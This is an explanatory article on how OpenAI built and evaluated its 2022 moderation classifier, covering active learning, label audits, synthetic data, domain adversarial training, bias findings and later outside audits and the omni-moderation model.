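The classifier has eight outputs, one for each of the five categories and one each for the levels S3, H2 and V2. Levels are useful because calling a group dishonest and calling for its members' deaths are both hateful but can have very different consequences. The levels also made labelling easier, because people disagreed less when they had a level for borderline cases.

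The taxonomy covers five of the nine kinds of text in OpenAI's content guidelines, and leaves out political text, spam, deception and malware. It also doesn't account for every context. Markov and colleagues would label "I will kill you" as violence, but acknowledge that it may be acceptable in fiction, so a customer like Latitude would still have needed its own rule for threats made by fictional characters.

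### Finding rare examples

Only 0.04% of the user prompts OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, and 0.017% involved hate with threats. To find 100 examples of hate with threats by random sampling, labellers would have had to read nearly 600,000 prompts.

OpenAI used active learning to reduce this work. The team first drew a large random sample of production traffic, masked personal information and scored each text with the latest version of the classifier. They then chose texts for people to label in three ways:

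1. They took some at random, so that part of the training data would resemble real traffic.
2. They took some that scored above a threshold in at least one category, since these were likely to be undesired.
3. They took some that scored closest to 0.5, where the classifier was least certain.

Each method makes up for a weakness in the others. High-scoring texts provide many undesired examples, but mostly of kinds the classifier already recognises. Texts it is unsure about show where it needs to distinguish better between undesired and acceptable content. Random texts can include harmful ones that it confidently scores as safe, which it can then be trained to recognise.

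Finally, the team adjusted the mix using metadata, the information attached to each text. They weighted samples by the square root of each group's count so that the largest groups would not crowd out the rest. Markov and colleagues don't specify the metadata, but suppose it is the application a text came from, and that one application supplies 10,000 texts and another supplies 100. If the team chose 110 texts in proportion to those counts, about 109 would come from the first application and one from the second. Weighting by the square roots, 100 and 10, would instead give 100 texts from the first and 10 from the second.

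### Checking the labels

People still had to label the chosen texts, and they often disagreed about what was hateful or violent. OpenAI held regular sessions to discuss difficult cases and disagreements between its outside labellers and its own auditors, then added examples and clearer definitions to the labelling instructions.

OpenAI also needed a way to check the quality of the labels. Accuracy, the share of labels that are correct, is nearly useless when undesired text is rare. If four texts in 10,000 involve self-harm, someone who marks every text safe is 99.96% accurate.

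Precision and recall are more informative than accuracy. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are actually undesired, and recall is the share of undesired texts that get flagged. If 20 of 1,000 texts are undesired and a classifier flags 25 texts, including 15 of those 20, its precision is 15/25, or 60%, and its recall is 15/20, or 75%. Its accuracy is 98.5%, only half a percentage point higher than that of a classifier that flags nothing.

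OpenAI's audits used the F1 score, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. In the example, it is about 0.67. For each category, the team randomly picked 10 texts that labellers had marked undesired and 10 that the model rated more than 50% likely to be undesired, then scored the labellers against the auditors' judgments. The first 10 showed whether labellers had marked harmless text as undesired, and the second 10 showed whether they had missed harmful text.

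This is a sensible use of an auditor's time, but it cannot show how much harmful text both the labellers and the model missed. Twenty texts per category is also a small sample, better for finding a labeller who has misunderstood a rule than for measuring a small improvement.

OpenAI also looked for labelling errors in the existing training data. It periodically split the data in two, trained a model on each half and used each model to score the other half. A model can memorise a wrong label it was trained on, so scoring unseen texts made its predictions more likely to differ from wrong labels. Staff audited a random portion of the texts where the prediction and the label differed. If more than 30% of the audited texts were mislabelled, people relabelled all the texts in dispute.

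### How much active learning helped

Precision and recall both change with the threshold, so Markov and colleagues compared classifiers using AUPRC, the area under a curve that plots precision against recall at every threshold.

Suppose a classifier ranks five texts by score, and only the first and third are undesired. A threshold that flags only the first gives a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2. Flagging the top three raises recall to 1 but lowers precision to 2/3. A common way to estimate AUPRC is to average the precision at the rank of each undesired text, which gives (1 + 2/3)/2, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking gives an AUPRC of 1. Random scores give roughly the share of texts that are undesired, or 0.02 if that share is 2%, so an AUPRC of 0.5 can be quite good for a rare category.

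The team then compared active learning with random sampling. Each method started from the same 6,000 labelled examples of public text and ran for three rounds. In each round, the team trained a classifier, used it to score 500,000 production texts, chose about 2,000 of them and added these to the training data once people had labelled them. About 40% of the texts chosen by active learning were undesired, against 3.4% of the random ones:

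| Category | Random sampling | Active learning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Sexual, minors (S3) | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate, threatening (H2) | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence, graphic (V2) | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |

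The overall advantage is too large to be due to chance, but some of the ratios are less precise than they look. The random sample had about 6,000 texts, from three rounds of 2,000, and 0.03% of that is about two. The highest ratio in the table, 22.3, therefore seems to be based on only two threatening texts. A third would have lowered it to about 15.

Active learning also produced better classifiers than random sampling did. After three rounds, it had improved AUPRC more in every category on a separate set of about 5,500 production texts.

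### Writing examples with GPT-3

Active learning needs an initial classifier, and OpenAI had trouble finding public examples of self-harm and graphic violence to train one, so it had GPT-3 write some. In a typical prompt, OpenAI asked for a forum post about a teenager's self-harm from a friend's point of view, with some spelling or grammar errors. The post had to include the word "camera" and avoid the term "self-harm". OpenAI chose such details at random to make the examples more varied, and banning the obvious term presumably helped keep the classifier from relying on it.

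Some categories were still short of examples after several rounds of active learning. For these, OpenAI gave GPT-3 real undesired texts to imitate and sent the results to labellers. OpenAI also inspected the generated texts by hand to avoid amplifying biases in the originals.

Early versions of the classifier were highly confident that the phrase "black women." was hateful, apparently because such words appeared so often in hateful training examples. To correct this, the team also created synthetic text from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", filling in either a group of people, such as Latinos, or an object, such as a black blanket. They labeled the sentences about people hateful and the sentences about objects safe, so the classifier had to use both the insult and its target to tell them apart.

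Adding 69,000 curated synthetic examples raised the average AUPRC for hate from 0.417 to 0.551, but AUPRC for graphic violence fell from 0.165 to 0.093. Adding 60,000 labelled production texts to the synthetic examples raised AUPRC for hate further, to 0.843.

In another test, the team generated twice as many synthetic examples as they had labelled ones and did not have people check them. If a prompt had asked for undesired text, they labelled the result undesired, whatever GPT-3 had written. Adding these examples made the classifier worse. Earlier studies had found such data useful, but many of them started with only a handful of labelled examples. Markov and colleagues suspect that wrong labels did more harm in their case because they already had a large, carefully labelled dataset.

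### Learning from public text

OpenAI also had about 90,000 labelled examples from academic datasets and the web. Public datasets often consist of short passages from places like Twitter and Wikipedia, while customers' production texts were usually much longer and contained prompts with several worked examples. A classifier trained on the public data therefore did poorly on production traffic.

The team tried to narrow the gap with domain adversarial training. One part of the model, the critic, learns to distinguish public text from production text. The rest learns to classify harmful text while making the two sources as hard as possible for the critic to distinguish. If this succeeds, the model's representations of text depend little on where the text came from, so what it learns from public examples should carry over to production traffic.

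The critic's measure of the difference is:

$$L_d = \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in D_s} f_d(f_z(x)) - \mathbb{E}_{x\in D_t} f_d(f_z(x))\,\right|$$

Here $x$ is a text, $D_s$ is the public data and $D_t$ is the production data. The function $f_z$ turns a text into a list of numbers that represents it, and the critic $f_d$ turns that list into a single number. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. If the critic's output averages 0.8 on public texts and 0.3 on production texts, then $L_d$ is 0.5.

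The full objective is:

$$\min_{\theta_z,\theta_c}\left\{L_c + \lambda \max_{\theta_d} L_d\right\}$$

$L_c$ is the classification error, which is high when the model mistakes harmful text for harmless text or the reverse. The symbols $\theta_z$, $\theta_c$ and $\theta_d$ stand for the adjustable numbers in the part that represents text, the part that classifies it and the critic, respectively. Training adjusts the critic to make $L_d$ as large as possible and adjusts the other two parts to make the whole sum as small as possible. The weight $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.01, determines how much the difference between the two kinds of text matters compared with classification errors. The team also kept each number in $\theta_d$ between -0.01 and 0.01 so that the critic couldn't increase $L_d$ just by scaling up its output.

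With these limits, $L_d$ approximates the Wasserstein distance, a measure of how far apart two distributions are. Training the critic requires only the source of each text, so the production texts need no labels. OpenAI used 100,000 of them.

The table shows AUPRC on production text without and with this method, as the team added more training data:

| Category | Public data only | Plus synthetic | Plus labelled production |
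|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.698 → 0.730 | 0.726 → 0.745 | 0.943 → 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.417 → 0.491 | 0.551 → 0.476 | 0.843 → 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.490 → 0.529 | 0.532 → 0.531 | 0.640 → 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.258 → 0.369 | 0.326 → 0.356 | 0.453 → 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.063 → 0.281 | 0.086 → 0.296 | 0.621 → 0.632 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.592 → 0.759 | 0.779 → 0.777 | 0.911 → 0.936 |
| Hate, threatening | 0.393 → 0.643 | 0.570 → 0.577 | 0.851 → 0.854 |
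| Violence, graphic | 0.165 → 0.453 | 0.093 → 0.507 | 0.443 → 0.533 |

Averaged over the eight categories, the gain falls from about 0.15 with public data alone to 0.08 with synthetic data and 0.02 with labelled production data. With the production data, the method slightly hurts performance in three categories but still helps with graphic violence. It is most useful at the start of a project, when a company has plenty of unlabelled traffic. A better early classifier also makes active learning more efficient because it is more accurate at picking out texts worth labelling.

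### Eight outputs and the words behind them

The classifier is a small GPT model that OpenAI had trained on a large body of text. The team replaced its last layer, which normally predicts the next token, with eight small networks called heads, each of which scores one category. They found that separate heads interfered with each other less than the eight outputs of a single network did, and had fewer parameters to train. Unlike the content filter, the new model could not produce text, so Markov and colleagues considered it very unlikely to leak the customers' writing it had learned from.

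An early version of the classifier treated "all immigrants." as hateful, even though the phrase makes no claim about immigrants. The training data contained 21 examples with the phrase, 17 of them hateful. One of the four safe examples was a warning that threatening to kill all immigrants would lead to jail. The classifier had apparently learned to associate the phrase itself with hate.

To find other cases, the team took texts from the training data and removed tokens one at a time until the score fell below 0.8. This cut the average text from 722 characters to 16, leaving the few words that mattered most to the score. The team checked these words against other companies' classifiers and keyword lists and estimated that about 97% were truly unsafe.

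This check is reassuring about stray words, but less so about context. "Kill" is on any list of unsafe words, but it is harmless in the warning about jail. A classifier that reacted to the word alone would pass the check and still misclassify the warning.

The team reviewed the other 3% by hand. Sometimes a full stop had raised the score. In other cases the remaining text was almost as long as the original, which suggested that the model had memorised it. The classifier also had trouble with misspellings and with offensive words that had spaces between the letters, which is an easy way to evade it.

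Staff also tried to fool each new version before release. They found that a "#" raised the score for hate, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets. The word "black" raised the scores for hate and violence, even in a sentence about hating black cats. The team then added synthetic examples and changed the mix of public datasets, which reduced these errors but did not eliminate them.

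## How well the classifier worked

### The comparison with Perspective

Markov and colleagues compared their classifier with Perspective, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that scores online comments for qualities such as toxicity, insult and threat. They ran both tools on OpenAI's test set of public text and on four outside datasets, and measured AUPRC, which summarizes precision and recall across all thresholds. An asterisk marks a score where the tool's categories only approximately matched the label.

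| Test set | Label | Perspective | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | Sexual | 0.871* | 0.970 |
| | Hate | 0.691 | 0.797 |
| | Violence | 0.520 | 0.737 |
| | Harassment | 0.390* | 0.619 |
| Jigsaw | Identity hate | 0.664 | 0.689 |
| | Insult | 0.881 | 0.855 |
| | Obscene | 0.950 | 0.835* |
| | Threat | 0.749 | 0.614* |
| | Toxic | 0.977 | 0.930* |
| TweetEval | Hate | 0.596 | 0.647 |
| | Offensive | 0.792* | 0.702* |
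| Stormfront | Hate | 0.875 | 0.905 |
| Reddit | Sexual | 0.896* | 0.942* |

OpenAI's lead on its own test set was expected, because the labels followed the same taxonomy that the classifier had learned. Its lead in detecting hate in TweetEval (a collection of tweets) and Stormfront (a white supremacist forum) is better evidence, because OpenAI hadn't trained on either. But the Stormfront test had only 478 texts, so a lead of 0.03 there is weak evidence.

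Perspective scored higher than OpenAI's classifier on four of the five Jigsaw labels, even though OpenAI had put about half of the Jigsaw data into its own training set. But OpenAI's classifier had no score for obscenity, so the team used its sexual score instead. This penalized the classifier for correctly giving low sexual scores to comments that were full of swear words but had no sexual content, which count as obscene under Jigsaw's label. Perspective had the same problem on OpenAI's test set, where the team used the highest of Perspective's scores for sexually explicit text, profanity and flirtation as its "sexual" score. The comparison mostly shows that each tool did best on labels like the ones it was built for.

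OpenAI's customers had more reason to care about production traffic, but Markov and colleagues could not share that test data for privacy and legal reasons, so nobody outside the company can rerun the production tests from their training experiments. Even with all the training data and domain adversarial training, harassment had the lowest score in those tests, which may help explain why OpenAI held that category back at launch. The test set was also small, at about 5,500 texts. A random sample of that size would contain around two prompts about self-harm, so the team had probably included a higher share of harmful text than real traffic contains, which would make precision look better than it was in use.

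### Rare categories and false alarms

Suppose a developer checks a million prompts and 400 of them (0.04%, the rate in OpenAI's sample) involve self-harm. If the classifier had 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, figures chosen only for illustration, it would flag 360 of those 400 prompts. It would also flag about 10,000 of the other 999,600, so only about 3.5% of the flagged prompts would involve self-harm.

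The same classifier would have a precision of 98.9% on a test set that was half self-harm. Out of 1,000 texts, it would flag 450 of the 500 harmful ones and 5 of the 500 harmless ones. In the million prompts, its false positive rate would have to fall to 0.036% for even half of its flags to be correct.

Whether 10,000 false alarms are acceptable depends on what happens after each one. Showing a helpline number to someone who doesn't need it does little harm, but closing their account, as Latitude's software did to some AI Dungeon players, does a lot. OpenAI's *Moderation*, the current guide for developers, advises treating the scores as signals, not as automatic decisions to block.

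### Rules without a category

Text could pass the endpoint and still break OpenAI's rules because the classifier had no category for spam, deception, malware or political campaigning. In March 2022, OpenAI had reported unexpected misuse that included racist roleplay and spam for dubious medical products. The endpoint had a decent chance of catching the roleplay but not the spam, which can be written in inoffensive language.

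OpenAI narrowed the gap a little in September 2024 by adding two "illicit" categories. One covers advice on wrongdoing, such as how to shoplift, and the other covers such advice when it also involves violence or weapons. These may catch a request for instructions on how to run a scam, but they may miss a finished scam email, which gives no such instructions. Political campaigning and spam still have no category.

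A flagged text hasn't necessarily broken the rules. The 2021 guidelines banned text that promoted or glorified violence, but the current violence category covers any depiction of death, violence or injury. In OpenAI's example, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence. A model's refusal to help with something harmful can also trigger a flag if it discusses the harm.

### Weaknesses OpenAI admitted

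Besides the classifier's trouble with misspellings, Markov and colleagues reported that the word "gay" could raise a text's score for hate and that "her" could raise its score for sexual content. They attributed this to social bias in text from the internet.

Only about 5% of the training examples were in languages other than English. Because nearly all of OpenAI's traffic was in English, the team had not rigorously tested the classifier on other languages. Much of the data came from an American context, and the team designed the taxonomy to fit that context. For example, the level for sexual acts that could be illegal in real life mostly followed US law.

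The labels were also open to dispute. Markov and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Zeerak Waseem, in which feminist and anti-racist activists systematically disagreed with crowd workers about what was hateful. OpenAI's meetings with its labellers could make their decisions more consistent, but the people under attack might still reject those decisions. Precision and recall don't measure this kind of disagreement, because both are calculated as if the labels were correct.

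### What outside audits found

Outside researchers have since tested the endpoint on far more text about social groups than OpenAI reported using. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, sent about five million queries to five commercial moderation services, including OpenAI's and Perspective. They used four datasets of hateful and harmless text, and OpenAI's endpoint made these errors:

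| Dataset | Type of text | Harmless text flagged | Hateful text missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civil Comments | Long comments, explicit hate | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| HateXplain | Short posts, explicit hate | 41.1% | 8.9% |
| SBIC | Human-written, implicit hate | 9.0% | 53.4% |
| ToxiGen | Partly machine-written, implicit hate | 5.6% | 33.2% |

Implicit hate expresses contempt without slurs or threats, for example through a stereotype or a sarcastic compliment. OpenAI's endpoint missed over half of the implicit hate in the SBIC dataset. It missed little of the explicit hate in the HateXplain dataset, but flagged two in five of the harmless posts there.

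The ToxiGen row probably contains a mistake. Hartmann and colleagues also report 70.3% accuracy on that dataset, half of which is hateful. With 5.6% of the harmless half wrongly flagged, this accuracy implies that the endpoint missed about 54% of the hateful half, not the 33.2% reported. The other four services' ToxiGen figures are consistent with each other. If the accuracy is right, OpenAI's endpoint was about equally bad at detecting both kinds of implicit hate.

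Hartmann and colleagues then tested whether mentioning a group was enough to change a score. They took sentences such as "Being gay is great", replaced "gay" with "straight", and compared the scores. They used 34 word pairs to make 25,738 pairs of artificial sentences and 9,190 pairs based on real posts. Words for LGBTQIA+ people raised the hate score on every service, but OpenAI's endpoint seemed the least biased of the five overall.

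They also read a sample of each service's errors. Neutral mentions of a group made up 15% of OpenAI's false positives, and reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves, made up another 10%. They thought a further 10% were in fact hateful and mislabeled in the dataset.

The tests ran from March to August 2024. Hartmann and colleagues give the version as text-moderation-001. They may have tested a later version, because their list of categories includes harassment, which the endpoint did not return at launch. Either way, the version they tested was older than the current model.

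#### Film plots and political arguments

Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues (2024), in *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation*, looked only at harmless text that moderation services wrongly flagged. They ran 543,859 comments and other short texts through five services, along with 23,722 longer texts, mostly summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as harmless if the film or episode was rated suitable for teenagers. They collected the summaries in summer 2024 and first published the paper that September, so they probably tested a predecessor of the current model.

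The ratio for each of nine identity groups is the false positive rate on text about the group divided by the rate on the whole dataset. A ratio of 2 means that the service wrongly flagged harmless text about the group at twice the overall rate. OpenAI's worst ratio on the short texts was 2.19, for non-Christian religions. Its overall false positive rate on those texts was about 20%, so it wrongly flagged roughly 44% of harmless texts about those religions. On the longer texts, its worst ratio was 5.05, for men, but the overall rate was only about 3%, so the rate for men was about 15%.

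Some of these errors are debatable. Proebsting and colleagues read 50 of the short texts that OpenAI's endpoint had wrongly flagged, and found that 42 were about politics and 23 contained biased speech against an identity group. OpenAI could reasonably call some of that speech hateful, even if the dataset labels it otherwise. Of the 50 longer texts they read, 29 involved violence and 25 sexual content. The high ratio for men may therefore have more to do with violent plots than with men.

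A simpler test supports this reading, using a dataset of short template sentences in which only the identity word changes. OpenAI's endpoint flagged none of the harmless sentences about men, women, Christians or disabled people, but its ratio was 3.59 for LGBT people and 1.83 for straight people. OpenAI had trained the classifier on similar templates, and it seems to have fixed the problem for most groups but not for sexual orientation.

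The results of *Lost in Moderation* and Proebsting's audit both depend on which sentences a dataset contains for each group. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) shows how much this can matter, although the result quoted here is for GLM, a Chinese language model, not OpenAI's endpoint. GLM wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. On matching sentences, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 percentage points. Eight of the 13 false positives about Black people were reclaimed slurs, which the test included only for some groups. Gaps in missed hate speech, however, persisted on matching sentences. Differences between groups in false positives therefore call for more caution than differences in misses.

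#### Disagreement between services

A developer's choice of service can matter as much as the choice of threshold. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) compared seven systems, including OpenAI's endpoint, on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups. Each sentence combined "all" or "some" with a group and a hateful phrase, and some added a call for exclusion or harm, according to a summary by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication. The systems often gave the same sentence markedly different scores. They agreed more about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or personal interests.

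Part of this disagreement may come from different definitions of hate. OpenAI counts text as hateful only if it targets a protected characteristic such as race, religion or disability, and classes abuse of other groups, such as chess players, as harassment. A service with a broader definition would give abuse of chess players a high hate score, and neither service would be wrong.

### The model that replaced it

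*Advancing Content Moderation* (AlDahoul, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested general-purpose language models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3 on tweets, articles and images, and found them more accurate than existing moderation tools, including OpenAI's. By then, OpenAI had built its own moderation model, omni-moderation, on GPT-4o. It released the model on 26 September 2024.

The largest improvement was in languages other than English. OpenAI reported that the new model scored 42% higher than its predecessor on an internal test of 40 languages and did better in 98% of them. Its score in Telugu was 6.4 times as high as the old model's, and its scores in Spanish, French, Chinese and several other languages exceeded the old model's score in English. As with the 2022 production results, outsiders cannot check these figures because the test is private.

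In June 2026 OpenAI published AUPRC figures for omni-moderation on text. The table sets them beside the 2022 classifier's results on OpenAI's public test set:

| Category | 2022 classifier | Omni-moderation |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 0.970 | 0.950 |
| Hate | 0.797 | 0.790 |
| Violence | 0.737 | 0.875 |
| Harassment | 0.619 | 0.832 |
| Self-harm | 0.807 | 0.841 |
| Sexual, minors | 0.764 | 0.872 |
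| Hate, threatening | 0.727 | 0.711 |
| Violence, graphic | 0.606 | 0.822 |

By these scores, the new model is much better at detecting harassment and violence but no better at detecting hate. The comparison is only approximate. OpenAI says it used the same public datasets as in 2022, but it gives only one score per category and does not specify which dataset the score comes from. It also reports scores for categories that were not in the 2022 taxonomy, such as illicit advice, so at least some of the labels must be new.

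OpenAI provided even less evidence on bias. It warned that the new model might also treat some groups unfairly, but the only figures it gave were from the 2022 experiment with synthetic sentences. Users have to run their own tests to find out whether the word "gay" still raises the hate score.

Omni-moderation is still the model in OpenAI's current guide, and the endpoint is still free. Developers can now also request moderation scores in the same call as a model's response. If the response is streamed, appearing piece by piece, the scores arrive only once it is complete, so a user may already have read the harmful part. The moderation model cannot check images for hate, harassment or sexual content involving minors. If a developer sends an image without text, it returns a score of 0 for these categories, which the developer could easily mistake for a clean result.

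The public test data from 2022 has outlasted the classifier. Proebsting and colleagues used it to test newer systems, including Meta's Llama Guard and Anthropic's Claude. The data is useful because it separates several kinds of harm and includes longer texts than most older datasets. But it is too small for many questions about bias. Their word search found only 32 texts that referred to disability and five that referred to straight people. Because the texts are public, newer models may also have been trained on them, which could inflate their scores.
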